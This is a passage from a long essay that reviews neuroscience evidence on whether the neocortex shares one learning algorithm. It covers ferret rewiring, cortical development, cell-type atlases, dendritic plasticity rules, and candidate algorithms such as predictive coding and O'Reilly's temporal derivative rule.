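The objection is stronger against the studies of blind people. Andro Zangaladze and colleagues showed in 1999 that magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex can disrupt sighted people's judgments of the orientation of a grating they touch. Lotfi Merabet and colleagues blindfolded sighted volunteers for five days, after which touch activated their visual cortex. The response disappeared within a day after the blindfolds came off, which is probably too fast for extensive new wiring to have grown and been lost. Even the response to language may not be unique to blind people, since Anna Seydell-Greenwald, Ella Striem-Amit and colleagues reported in 2023 that spoken language activates V1 in sighted people.

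There are possible routes for such signals. *Unidirectional monosynaptic connections from auditory areas to the primary visual cortex* traced direct links from auditory areas to the primary visual cortex (V1) in marmoset monkeys. Auditory areas contained less than 1% of the labelled cells that projected to V1, and in several cases the researchers found none there. A link this sparse could give a blind person's V1 some access to sound, but the link would have to become stronger or much of the signal would have to arrive by indirect routes.

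In 2025 Hunter Schone, Makin and colleagues reported scans of three adults taken before they lost an arm and up to five years afterwards. The map of the missing hand survived, and the region for the lips had not spread into it. This is hard to reconcile with the older idea that the regions for neighbouring body parts take over unused cortex. It is weak evidence about newborn ferrets or people born blind, because their brains were still developing when the input changed.

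Elizabeth Saccone, Mengyu Tian and Bedny defended nearly the opposite view in 2024. They described infant cortex as "pluripotent", meaning that the same tissue can develop quite different functions. In their account, inborn long-distance connections limit the functions each area can develop, and experience determines which ones it does. The visual cortex has strong connections with frontal areas involved in thought, so it may take on similar functions when it receives no visual input. Tian, Bedny and colleagues found some support for this when they compared 475 infants with blind and sighted adults. Activity in the infants' secondary visual areas was more closely coupled with the frontal cortex than with the areas for hearing, touch and movement. Blind adults show the same pattern, while sighted adults show the reverse.

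Both sides therefore accept that the brain has inborn routes that can carry nonvisual signals to the visual cortex. They disagree about how much the cortex can change what it does with those signals. The language evidence seems to favor Bedny's side. Disrupting the visual cortex impairs some language tasks in blind people, whereas activity in V1 when sighted people hear speech doesn't establish that V1 helps them understand it. The case would be stronger if researchers had applied the same disruption to blind and sighted people on a wider range of language tasks.

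If Makin and Krakauer are right, the idea that any piece of cortex can learn anything is wrong. Mountcastle had already rejected that idea. Cortical areas could still share a learning rule, with each area using it to strengthen or weaken connections it has had since birth.

### Inherited circuits and inherited switches

Suppose that A1 and V1 inherit almost the same circuit. Sharma and colleagues described a standard account of how V1 becomes selective for angle, in which signals from the thalamus arrive with a slight bias towards one angle and connections among cortical cells amplify that bias. If A1 contains the same kind of amplifier, it would become selective for angle as soon as it received visual signals, and experience would be needed only to maintain the circuit.

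Work on fish suggests that development alone can build a good deal of visual circuitry. In 2024 Dániel Barabási, Florian Engert and colleagues raised zebrafish larvae in a drug that silenced their neurons. When the researchers washed the drug out, the fish followed moving patterns in the correct direction 75% to 90% of the time. Their circuits had formed without the electrical activity that learning normally requires, so a working visual circuit is not by itself proof of learning. But fish have no neocortex and following a moving pattern is a simple skill, so the result doesn't show how ferrets acquire their visual skills.

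Some evidence also supports the explanation that Zhu once favoured, in which the cortex switches on an inherited programme to suit its input. In 2014 Gabrielle Pouchelon, Denis Jabaudon and colleagues removed the usual thalamic input to part of the touch cortex in mice, and fibres from a different part of the thalamus moved in. The new input changed what kind of cell the receiving cortical cells became, and they turned on genes typical of the area where those fibres normally end.

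A switch in the ferrets would have to work differently, because A1 still received its fibres from the auditory thalamus. Sur's laboratory found that cutting off the normal input did not change the genes that distinguish the auditory thalamus from the visual one. The identity of the incoming fibres had apparently stayed the same, so the pattern of activity would have to trigger the switch, which is possible but makes the explanation more complicated.

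Switching also explains some cases much better than others. It could account for the ferrets' edge detectors, since ferrets inherit whatever genes help build a visual system. It could also account for language in the visual cortex, because nearly every cell carries the full genome, including any genes for language. It does not easily explain skills too recent to have evolved. No inherited programme can specify the Braille alphabet, for example, so people must learn at least the details. A supporter of switching could reply that the brain selects an inherited programme for recognising shapes and then learns the particular shapes.

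### Separating learning from switching

The best way to tell these explanations apart would be to give rewired cortex patterns that ferrets' ancestors never saw. With ordinary images, both a learner and an inherited visual programme should produce edge detectors, because edges are common in nature.

In 1999 Frank Sengpiel and colleagues tried a mild version in normal kittens, raising them to see stripes of only one orientation. The area of V1 that preferred that orientation became up to twice as large as the area that preferred the one at right angles to it. Some cells still preferred orientations the kittens had never seen, so experience had changed the map but had not created it from nothing.

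A stronger test could use two groups of newborn ferrets, all with visual input to A1. From the time their eyes opened, they would see only artificial displays. In the simplest case, each display has four spots of light in a row, which flicker with equal variance. Spots 1 and 3 tend to brighten together for one group, and spots 1 and 4 for the other. All other pairs are unrelated, and both groups see the same amount of light.

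If each spot has a variance of 1 and the linked pair has a covariance of 0.8, the covariance matrix for the first group stretches the direction (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) most, by a factor of 1.8, compared with at most 1 for any pattern that leaves out the linked pair. Under Oja's rule, a cell in this group would therefore come to respond to spots 1 and 3 together. In the second group, the same cell would end up with weights of (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) and respond to spots 1 and 4. If visual input merely switches on an inherited edge detector, the two groups should instead develop much the same cells, which would link neighbouring spots.

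Real cortex wouldn't follow Oja's rule exactly, and its existing wiring would probably favour neighbouring spots to some extent, so the experimenters would need to measure the difference between the two groups. They would also need a comparison group in which a drug blocked synaptic changes in A1 during the same period. If learning in A1 caused the difference, the drug should remove most of it. Recordings from the auditory thalamus could rule out learning there as the cause.

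Even a clear result would show only that rewired A1 can learn unfamiliar structure. Two areas can learn the same structure by different rules. To find out whether areas share a learning rule, researchers would have to measure how synapses in both sensory and frontal areas change in response to the same controlled sequences of activity.

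## Whether the cortex is built and trained the same way everywhere

Neuroscientists don't seem to have compared the learning rules of sensory and frontal areas in that way yet. But they have counted the neurons in different areas, traced some of their connections, measured which genes their cells use, and worked out when the differences between areas appear during development. Most of this evidence concerns structure, so it bears more directly on Mountcastle's claim about processing than on Ng's claim about learning.

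### Counting neurons

The best-known evidence for a uniform cortex comes from Rockel, Hiorns and Powell, who in 1980 published counts of the neurons in narrow columns running through the full depth of the cortex, in several areas and species. According to *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex of humans*, a column 0.03 millimetres wide held between 80 and 120 neurons almost everywhere they looked. The main exception was V1 in primates, where a column held about 270. These counts led some neuroscientists to think that the cortex consists of many copies of one standard column, with a fixed set of cell types and connections.

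Later studies sampled the cortex much more densely. Researchers can now dissolve a piece of brain into an even suspension of cell nuclei and estimate from a few drops how many neurons it held. *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex* contrasts 141 samples of baboon cortex with the six sites in the 1980 report, and describes a gradual change across the whole cortical sheet. In humans, the number of neurons under a given area of surface varies three- to fourfold and is highest at the back, according to *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*. *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* reports systematic differences between areas in mice too. The matter isn't completely settled, because Carlo and Stevens repeated the 1980 study with modern counting methods in 2013 and got much the same answer. Part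 of the disagreement may come from where researchers sampled, since a gradient is easy to miss with only a handful of sites.

This disagreement over neuron counts matters little. Equal counts wouldn't be strong evidence of a shared operation, since two electronic circuits with the same number of transistors can do completely different things. Unequal counts wouldn't be strong evidence against a shared learning rule either, since Oja's rule works with two inputs or two thousand.

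The shape of the neurons probably matters more. A neuron receives most of its inputs on branches called dendrites. In monkeys, one kind of cell in the third layer has small, simple dendrites in V1, and larger, more branched dendrites more densely covered with synapses in later visual areas. Cells in those later areas can therefore combine more inputs, which could change what they compute even if they learn the same way as cells in V1.

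### A shared circuit with variations

In 2015 Kenneth Harris and Gordon Shepherd reviewed research on connections within the cortex and concluded that its areas share a basic circuit with local modifications. They sorted excitatory neurons, which make their targets more likely to fire, into three main classes by where they send signals. Intratelencephalic cells mostly signal to other parts of the cortex, pyramidal tract cells to the brainstem and spinal cord, and corticothalamic cells back to the thalamus.

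The classes also connect to one another in a typical pattern. Signals from the thalamus strongly excite intratelencephalic cells in the fourth layer, which excite others in the second and third layers. Those excite cells in the fifth layer, including the pyramidal tract cells that carry signals out of the cortex. Pyramidal tract cells send few connections back to the intratelencephalic cells that excite them.

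Harris and Shepherd called this arrangement "serially homologous", the biological term for the way a hand resembles a foot. Marblestone had used the same comparison. Mountcastle could accept most of this account, and so could Marcus and colleagues, but they disagree about whether the modifications change how a common operation runs or replace it with a different one.

Changes to artificial networks can be divided in a similar way. Making a layer wider changes a setting, and engineers can let a computer search for the best width. Adding a separate memory introduces a new component, which someone has to think of first. If cortical areas differ mostly in their settings, a developer who had copied one area might find the settings for the others by trial and error. There could be many to find, since small-brained mammals have about 10 to 15 areas and humans may have nearly 200, according to *Variation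 and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

### How areas become different before birth

In an embryo, the neurons of the cortex come from dividing cells that line the fluid-filled spaces deep in the brain. The new neurons move outwards along supporting fibres to the patch of cortex above them. In 1988 Pasko Rakic proposed that the dividing cells already carry a rough map of the future areas, which he called a protomap. The following year Dennis O'Leary argued that the early cortex, which he called a "protocortex", is much the same everywhere and becomes divided into areas mainly because different parts of it receive different fibres from the thalamus.

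If Rakic is right, the parts of a cortex that never receives those fibres should still start to differ in the usual places, whereas if O'Leary is right, they should stay much alike.

Chemical gradients can make cells develop according to their position, as the protomap account requires. Cells at the front of the embryonic cortex release a protein called FGF8, which becomes more dilute further back. Suppose its concentration halves every 0.1 millimetres, and a gene switches on wherever the concentration is above a fixed threshold, equal to a quarter of the level at the front. The gene will be active in the first 0.2 millimetres. If the cells release twice as much FGF8, the threshold stays the same and the border moves back to 0.3 millimetres. A smooth gradient can therefore produce a definite border, and a change in the gradient can move it.

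In 2001 Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove tested this in mouse embryos. When they added FGF8 at the front of the cortex, areas shifted backwards. When they created a second source of FGF8 at the back, some mice grew a partial second whisker map in the touch cortex. In 1999 Miyashita-Lin and colleagues had studied mutant mice in which fibres from the thalamus don't reach the cortex. The usual boundaries of gene activity still appeared by birth, as Rakic's account predicts.

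Inputs matter more at later stages. In 2013 Chou and colleagues removed the visual thalamus's input to V1 in mice, and many of the genetic differences between V1 and the neighbouring visual areas failed to develop. It seems likely that gradients set up a rough map and incoming fibres fill in much of the detail. The rewired ferrets also fit this account, since visual input changed the layout of A1 but did not turn it into a perfect copy of V1.

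Human development seems to follow a similar course. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* (2025) describes more than 18 million cells from eight areas of fetal cortex at seven ages. Most areas changed gradually into one another from front to back, as one would expect from gradients. Surprisingly, though, there was already a sharp border between V1 and the next visual area, V2, by week 20 of pregnancy. A fetus of that age has seen nothing, so visual experience can't explain the border. But fibres from the thalamus have reached the tissue just below the cortex by then, so they might have helped to create it.

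Many of these early differences fade. The review *Cortical Cartography* describes studies in which gene activity differed clearly between areas during development and became more alike with age, except in V1 and part of the prefrontal cortex. An early difference may therefore mainly guide how the cortex is built.

Neither account conflicts with a single learning rule. Genes could determine where each area's fibres come from and go to, and the same rule could then train every area on whatever signals arrive. But the protomap evidence means that some differences between V1 and a frontal area exist before either has learned anything.

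### Cell types in the adult human cortex

If areas of the cortex performed fundamentally different operations, we might expect them to contain different kinds of cell. *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization* (Jorstad, Close and colleagues, 2023) compared the cells in eight areas of the adult human cortex. Four were the primary areas for movement, touch, hearing and vision. The other four, which included part of the prefrontal cortex, have less direct links to the senses. The study measured which genes were active in each of more than 1.1 million cell nuclei from the brains of five donors, then grouped the nuclei by similarity.

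The cortex looked uniform at a coarse level, with all 24 broad groups of cells present in all eight areas. Neurons typical of the fourth layer appeared even in the motor cortex, where that layer isn't visible under an ordinary microscope. But the proportions varied a lot. These fourth-layer neurons made up from 3% to 30% of an area's excitatory neurons. The share of fifth-layer cells that signal to structures outside the cortex ranged from 0.1% to 5%.

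More differences appeared when the researchers divided the cells into 153 finer types. V1 again stood out the most: 92 of the types were either more or less common there than elsewhere, compared with a median of 17 across all the areas. Several types of neuron occurred only in V1. It also had about 4.5 excitatory neurons for every inhibitory one, compared with about 2 in the other areas. Jorstad and colleagues concluded that areas of the cortex share a common architecture but differ in its finer details.

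Areas close together on the cortical sheet tended to have similar cells, even when they did different jobs. The movement and touch areas lie side by side, and the researchers' analysis largely mixed their neurons together. Moving a finger and feeling a touch on it are very different tasks, so this similarity gives modest support to Mountcastle's idea that an area's connections determine what it does.

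Among the genes that varied between areas, many of those that changed gradually from front to back help steer growing nerve fibres, so they may affect which areas connect rather than how each one works. Others encode the channels that control a neuron's electrical activity, which could change its response to the same input. *Single-cell multiomic human brain atlas reveals regulatory drivers of cortical regionality* (2026) adds measurements of which stretches of DNA are accessible in individual cells from nine regions in six donors, to find out what controls such differences. But this kind of atlas can't reveal a learning rule, because two cells may use the same genes and still have synapses that respond differently to experience.

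The results for V1 are a problem for the argument about mammal-level vision. V1 is the visual area neuroscientists have studied most, but it is the least typical of the eight human areas, so a developer who copied it closely would have a poor guide to the rest. Jorstad and colleagues note that mouse V1 resembles other mouse areas much more closely, so it might be a better guide.

### A wiring map of four visual areas

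Since Marblestone wrote to Karnofsky, the MICrONS project has produced a detailed wiring map of parts of four cortical areas in a mouse (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*). The researchers first recorded the activity of more than 70,000 excitatory neurons while the mouse watched videos. They then cut the same tissue into very thin slices, photographed them with an electron microscope and reconstructed the cells by computer. The reconstruction contains about 60,000 excitatory neurons and 500 million synapses, according to *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*.

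Because the map combines activity with wiring, researchers can compare how neurons respond with how they connect. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that neurons with similar responses are more likely to be connected, both within an area and between areas. Hebbian learning would tend to produce this pattern, but so could a programme of growth that linked related cells before birth. The pattern is therefore compatible with a shared learning rule but is not good evidence for one.

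The mapped patch is about 1.2 by 1.1 millimetres and lies where V1 meets three other visual areas. Even if the wiring were identical in all four, this would be weak evidence about the rest of the cortex, since neighbouring areas tend to be alike. A map of the same quality from a frontal area would be a much better test. The data also come from only one mouse, and the electron microscope images capture only one moment. They don't show how a synapse reached its present size, and researchers have to watch synapses change to infer a learning rule.

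### Two learning rules in one neuron

Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, did this in the motor cortex of mice, with a common type of excitatory neuron in the second and third layers. These neurons have two sets of dendrites: apical ones, which reach towards the surface of the brain, and basal ones, which branch out near the cell body.

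Dolan (2025), in *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*, describes the experiment, in which mice learned over two weeks to press a lever for water when they heard a tone. One light-emitting sensor recorded when a chemical signal arrived at an individual synapse, and another recorded the activity of the receiving neuron. The researchers could therefore compare these recordings with whether each synapse later grew stronger.

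Basal synapses tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, much as Hebb proposed. Apical synapses tended to strengthen if they were active at the same time as their neighbours on the dendrite, whether or not the neuron fired. When Wright and colleagues stopped some of the neurons from firing, their basal synapses strengthened much less, but their apical synapses were unaffected.

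The apical result rules out the original form of Oja's rule for those synapses. The rule multiplies every change by the neuron's output, so a neuron that never fires should never learn. The result also conflicts with the common assumption that a neuron uses one rule throughout, and UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* reports that the finding surprised the researchers.

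The one learning algorithm hypothesis could still be true. The study found two rules inside single neurons, whereas the hypothesis concerns what different parts of the brain have in common. If similar neurons in every area have the same two rules, learning is still uniform across the cortex, though describing it takes longer. By Marblestone's standard of 20 or 30 processes, one more rule makes little difference.

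What looks like two rules may also be one rule in two different places. Suppose that any active synapse strengthens when the local voltage is above 0.5, and that the voltage is

V = aS + bN

Here S is 1 if the neuron fires, N is 1 if nearby synapses are active, and each is otherwise 0. Basal dendrites are close to the cell body, so firing affects them strongly, and they might have a = 1 and b = 0.2. Apical dendrites are further away and might have a = 0.2 and b = 1. If the neuron fires while the neighbouring synapses are silent, V is 1 at a basal synapse and 0.2 at an apical one, so only the basal one strengthens. If the neighbours are active and the neuron is silent, the values are reversed and only the apical one strengthens. Stopping the neuron from firing keeps V at 0.2 or below in the basal dendrites but leaves it as high as 1 in the apical ones, so this single rule reproduces the main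 results.

These numbers are invented, but modellers have tried realistic versions of the idea. Ebner, Clopath and colleagues (2018), in *A novel synaptic plasticity rule for detailed model neurons with realistic dendrites*, applied one rule to a detailed model of a fifth-layer neuron and reproduced the results of several earlier experiments. They modelled a different type of cell and did not have the 2025 data, so their rule may not explain those data. Wright and Komiyama (2025), in *Your brain doesn’t learn the way we thought*, write that they don't yet know exactly why or how the two sets of synapses differ.

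Even if the rules really are distinct, they may be parts of one algorithm. The simplest example is a chain in which an input x passes through a connection of strength u and then another of strength v, so that the output is y = vux. The goal is to reduce the squared difference between y and a target t. The standard way to do this changes the two connections by

Δu = η(t − y)vx and Δv = η(t − y)ux

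With x = 1, u = 0.5, v = −2 and t = 0, the output is −1 and the error t − y is 1. If η is 0.1, u falls by 0.2 and v rises by 0.05. The new output is −1.95 × 0.3, or about −0.59, which is closer to the target. Someone who measured only the two connections would see the same error lower one and raise the other, and might report two opposite rules, even though both changes come from one procedure for reducing that error. This procedure is a simple case of backpropagation. Several proposed algorithms for the cortex work in a broadly similar way, with different roles for the apical and basal dendrites.

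Evidence that frontal and visual areas follow different rules would be a more serious problem for the hypothesis. The 2025 study covered one type of neuron in one area, so it can't show whether they do. *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity* (Godenzini, Shai and Palmer, 2022) examined the same type of neuron in the auditory cortex of mice. After the mice learned to fear a sound, their neurons' responses to it grew stronger in the uppermost dendrites but not in the basal ones. In the motor cortex, synapses strengthened in both places. That might reflect a difference between areas, but the tasks also differed, and the 2022 study measured the responses of dendrites rather than changes at single synapses.

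### The same algorithms for sight, sound and touch

Another approach is to start with an algorithm and check whether it produces what neuroscientists find in several areas of the cortex. *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity* (2011), by Saxe, Bhand, Ng and colleagues, did this and is probably the most direct test of the idea that Ng taught. It used five existing algorithms that learn without labels, including sparse coding and K-means, which sorts inputs into groups around typical examples.

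The researchers trained each algorithm separately on data for sight, hearing and touch, after processing the data in a simple imitation of what happens to signals before they reach the cortex. For sight, they used patches cut from ten photographs of outdoor scenes, and for hearing, recordings of speech and natural sounds. No suitable data existed for touch, so volunteers in blue latex gloves picked up objects dusted with white powder, which left marks showing where the hand had touched each object. The team collected 1,248 grasps.

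All five algorithms produced artificial cells broadly like those that other researchers had measured in the V1 and touch cortex of macaques and the A1 of cats. In the touch data, for example, most cells responded to part of a single finger, and cells for the palm responded to larger areas. None of the five produced the V1 cells that respond to a plain blob of light, and in all five the A1 cells had the wrong sensitivity to how quickly sounds change.

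A match with normal adult animals doesn't show that the animals learned these responses, because evolution could have adapted the circuits to the same natural scenes and sounds. So Saxe and colleagues also imitated three experiments in which animals had grown up or lived with unusual input. Kittens had worn goggles that restricted what they saw to one orientation, rats had heard the same pulsing tone repeatedly, and surgeons had joined two of a monkey's fingers. In each case the cortex had changed to reflect the new input. The algorithms changed in similar ways when the researchers altered the photographs, added a tone to the recordings and fused two fingers of the gloves. After the surgery, for instance, some of the monkey's cells responded to both joined fingers, which cells in that area don't normally do, and all five algorithms developed cells like this.

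The fits were somewhat inflated because the researchers trained about 60,000 models and chose the best settings separately for each sense. As a check, they chose the settings using one sense and tested them on the other two. The fits got slightly worse, but the algorithms still succeeded and failed on the same features. This is roughly what one would expect from a common method with local adjustments.

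The larger problem is that all five algorithms did about equally well, so the fits can't show whether V1 and A1 use the same one. Cannell's evidence from computing had the same problem. Saxe and colleagues suggested that the five behave alike because each is designed to preserve information about its input while keeping only a few cells active at a time. Their study therefore supports a shared general objective across sensory areas more strongly than a shared learning rule. They claimed only that a similar process could, in principle, operate throughout the primary sensory areas.

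Their method is hard to extend to areas that handle planning or language. A researcher can photograph what an eye sees, but the input to a prefrontal area is the activity of many other areas, which nobody can collect in the same way. That input also depends on what those areas have already learned. Researchers also have no agreed catalogue of prefrontal responses to compare the results with, as they do for responses to edges in V1.

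The algorithms were also solving an easier problem. Each learned one layer of features directly from its input, so it hardly had to deal with credit assignment across many stages. A system probably needs that kind of credit assignment to connect the sound of a sentence with its meaning. Large language models learn language by a general method, but they have many layers and learn to predict the next word, so their success can't be credited to the kind of learning that Saxe and colleagues tested. Planning requires more than finding patterns in the input, because an animal has to compare the consequences of its options. K-means could group a mouse's possible routes to food by similarity, but it has no way to select the one that avoids the cat.

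## Proposed algorithms for the cortex

The cortex can't avoid the credit assignment problem as easily as the methods that Saxe and colleagues tested. Signals from the eye pass through several areas before they affect what an animal does, so if a cat misjudges a jump, the connections at fault could be anywhere along the way. Anyone who proposes a learning algorithm for the whole cortex has to explain how the brain finds those connections, or why it doesn't need to. The one learning algorithm hypothesis is also hard to test until someone writes an algorithm down, because nobody can check whether two areas follow it.

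### Why textbook backpropagation doesn't fit real neurons

Backpropagation solves credit assignment in artificial networks, but Francis Crick doubted in 1989 that real neurons could use it, and many neuroscientists still doubt it. The chain of two connections, u and v, shows one difficulty. The right change to u, η(t − y)vx, depends on the strength of v. A computer can look up v, but in a brain v would be a different synapse, perhaps in a different cortical area, and there is no obvious way for information about its strength to reach u. This is known as the weight transport problem. Fibres do run back towards the senses, but they have their own synapses, which needn't match the ones that carried the signal forwards.

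*'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) lists several other difficulties. Textbook backpropagation produces an answer in one phase and learns from it in another, and the network has to store its activity in between, but a brain receives new input all the time. The errors also don't change the network's activity as they travel back through it, whereas teaching signals strongly affect the activity of real neurons. Finally, errors can be negative, but a neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero.

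Theorists have at least partial answers to most of these problems. For weight transport, suppose that a forward connection and the matching backward one start with different strengths but always receive the same change, which is plausible if the change depends only on the activity of the two neurons they join. If both connections also lose 1% of their strength at every step, the gap between them shrinks by 1% a step, to 37% of its original size after 100 steps. The two strengths eventually become nearly equal, without either synapse receiving information about the other's strength.

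Some evidence also suggests that the brain sends tailored errors to individual neurons, as backpropagation requires, and not just one global signal of success or failure. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained mice to control two intermingled groups of fifth-layer neurons, with only four or five in each group. According to Max and colleagues, the difference between activity in a neuron's uppermost dendrites and activity in its cell body tracked the error in opposite ways in two populations of neurons. The task was unusual, so the finding may not extend to ordinary learning. It also fits several proposed algorithms equally well.

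### Predictive coding

In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that higher visual areas send predictions down to lower ones, and that the lower areas send back only the errors in those predictions. They trained a model that works this way on pictures of natural scenes. Some of its error neurons responded strongly to a short bar but weakly to a long one, as some cells in V1 do. Long edges are common in nature, so the higher level learned to predict long bars, which left little error.

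Later researchers turned predictive coding into a general way of training networks with many layers. In the simplest version, the network follows three equations:

εₗ = xₗ − wₗ₋₁xₗ₋₁

Δxₗ = γ(−εₗ + wₗᵀεₗ₊₁)

Δwₗ = αεₗ₊₁xₗᵀ

Here xₗ is the activity of layer l, wₗ is the set of connections from that layer to the next, and γ and α are step sizes. The first equation defines a layer's error as its activity minus the previous layer's prediction. When an outcome arrives, activity throughout the network settles according to the second equation, which balances a layer's own error against the errors it causes in the next layer. The third equation then changes each connection in proportion to the product of the activity at one end and the error at the other. This is a form of Hebbian learning that uses only quantities available near the synapse.

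*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river. One day it smells salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. The example's network has one input neuron for the sight, one hidden neuron, and two output neurons for the sound and the smell. All three connection weights start at 1, so an input of 1 predicts 1 for both outputs. The actual outcome is 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell.

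With the input and outputs held at these values, only the hidden neuron's activity, h, can change. The second equation becomes

Δh = γ[−(h − 1) + (0 − h) + (1 − h)] = γ(2 − 3h)

If γ is 0.1, h falls from 1 to 0.9, then to 0.83, and settles at about 0.67. At that point the error is −0.33 for the hidden neuron, −0.67 for the sound and 0.33 for the smell. With α at 0.2, the connection from sight to the hidden neuron falls to 0.93. The hidden neuron's connection to the sound falls to 0.91, and its connection to the smell rises to 1.04. The next time the bear sees the river, it expects the sound at 0.85 and the smell at 0.97. A few more rounds would remove most of the remaining error.

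The biological evidence for predictive coding comes mainly from neurons that respond when something unexpected happens. Max and colleagues cite such responses in people, monkeys, mice and birds. They also cite evidence that cells in the second and third layers signal errors in visual, auditory and motor areas, as one would expect if these areas learn in the same way. But a response to surprise could direct the animal's attention to whatever was unexpected, rather than serve as a teaching signal.

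Researchers had long trained predictive coding networks only on fairly small problems. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained one with ten layers on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The network's five best guesses missed the correct category for 13.23% of test pictures, compared with 12.20% for the same network trained by backpropagation. *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues, 2022) had suggested that this kind of performance was possible by proving that learning in these networks stops only where backpropagation would also stop, though such a stopping point isn't always a good solution.

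The ImageNet result is good evidence that the method can scale, but weaker evidence about brains. The network was convolutional, meaning it used many copies of the same neuron, and no one knows how a brain would keep the copies identical. Kerjan and colleagues also calculated each change in the connections from two settled states, one with the outputs pushed slightly towards the right answer and one pushed slightly away. They acknowledge that this is hard to justify from neuroscience. A version that needed only one settled state did almost as well, with an error of 14.02%.

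### Prospective configuration

Song and colleagues think settling has benefits beyond delivering errors. They call the principle prospective configuration, because the activity settles into roughly the pattern the network should produce after learning. The connections then change to make that pattern permanent. In backpropagation, the connections change first and the activity changes as a result.

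The bear example shows why the order might matter. Backpropagation leaves the hidden neuron at 1 and finds an error only in the sound. With the same learning rate of 0.2, it lowers both connections on the path from sight to sound to 0.8. The predicted sound falls to 0.64, but the predicted smell also falls to 0.8, although it was already correct. The smell therefore falls by 0.56 for every 1 that the sound falls, compared with 0.17 under predictive coding. In predictive coding, the hidden neuron settles to a lower value before the connections change. This creates an error in the smell, and the network strengthens the connection from the hidden neuron to smell to compensate.

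This reduced interference also helped in larger tests by Song and colleagues. Their networks forgot less than those trained by backpropagation when training alternated between two tasks. They also learned better from few examples, and from one example at a time, which is how animals have to learn. The largest test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Outside perception, the networks learned to solve three simple control problems by trial and error, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. The main disadvantage is that the network has to settle before every change, which took around 60 steps in most of these simulations.

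The evidence from people is more interesting because some of it concerns decisions. In one experiment, volunteers moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course, in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. After the volunteers had stopped compensating, the experimenters gave them a single trial that combined the red background with the push previously paired with blue. This changed how the volunteers compensated on the next blue trial, even though they hadn't just seen blue. In a predictive coding network, the push reactivates a hidden neuron that represents the blue context, which allows the neuron's connections to change. Under backpropagation that neuron stays inactive, so its connections don't change.

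In another experiment, people chose between two options, one of which was always more likely to pay off. When a choice went unrewarded, a signal in the medial prefrontal cortex suggested that they lowered their opinion of that option and also raised their opinion of the other. A small predictive coding network learned to do the same. These matches show that the principle can explain more than vision. But other researchers had already explained both results with more abstract models, in which people infer the hidden state of the situation. No one has yet shown that cortical activity settles first and synapses then change to preserve it.

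The largest success of a predictive coding network, on ImageNet, comes from the version that behaves most like backpropagation. Kerjan and colleagues pushed the outputs only slightly, and with a very small push the resulting changes match those of backpropagation. Song and colleagues regard such small pushes as unnatural and attribute the advantages of their networks to fixing the outputs firmly at the right answer. The benefits of prospective configuration therefore remain untested at the scale of ImageNet.

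### The temporal derivative account

Randall O'Reilly, a neuroscientist at the Astera Institute and the University of California, Davis, thinks the brain doesn't need error neurons. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026), he proposes that changes over time in the activity of ordinary neurons represent the error. The cortex first produces a prediction, and the outcome arrives about a tenth of a second later. If the outcome is stronger than the prediction, the neurons that made the prediction become more active, and connections running in both directions spread this change to other areas. The change in each neuron's activity is a good estimate of the error that backpropagation would have sent it.

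O'Reilly derived a method of this kind from backpropagation in 1996. One common form of the rule is

Δw = η(x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻)

where x is the activity of the sending neuron and y that of the receiving one. The minus signs mark activity during the prediction, and the plus signs mark activity during the outcome. A connection strengthens if its two neurons are jointly more active during the outcome than they were during the prediction, and weakens if they are less active.

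The brain would need something to alternate between predictions and outcomes. O'Reilly proposes that the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with the visual areas, does this. Many fairly weak connections from higher cortical areas produce a prediction there. A few very strong connections from lower areas deliver the outcome in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and are quiet in between. The pulvinar passes on the prediction and then the outcome, and the synapses respond to the difference, so the pulvinar doesn't have to subtract one from the other. He gives another part of the thalamus the same role for the frontal cortex, so his account covers planning areas as well as sensory ones.

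Each synapse still has to detect a change over time, which it could do by comparing a fast average of recent activity with a slow one. Suppose activity rises from 25 to 50 halfway through a 200-millisecond cycle. A fast average that covers only the second half is 50, while a slow one that covers the whole cycle is 37.5. The fast average minus the slow one is positive, so the synapse strengthens. If activity falls from 50 to 25, the difference is negative, and if activity stays constant, the difference is zero. O'Reilly suggests that two enzymes that compete to strengthen and weaken synapses could act as the two averages if one responds faster than the other.

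Jang, Flores and colleagues, including O'Reilly, tested the prediction in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (2026). They stimulated pairs of connected neurons at 25 or 50 pulses a second for 100 milliseconds, then at either rate for another 100 milliseconds, and repeated each pattern ten times.

| First half | Second half | x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻ | Effect on the synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
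| 25 | 50 | 1,875 | stronger |
| 50 | 25 | −1,875 | weaker |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | no net change |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | no net change |

The last row is the most informative. A simple Hebbian rule predicts that the synapse should strengthen most when both neurons are most active, but 50 pulses throughout had no net effect. The first two rows had opposite effects, even though they contain the same total activity in a different order. Jang and colleagues used slices of mouse hippocampus, so the experiment doesn't show that synapses in the neocortex behave the same way.

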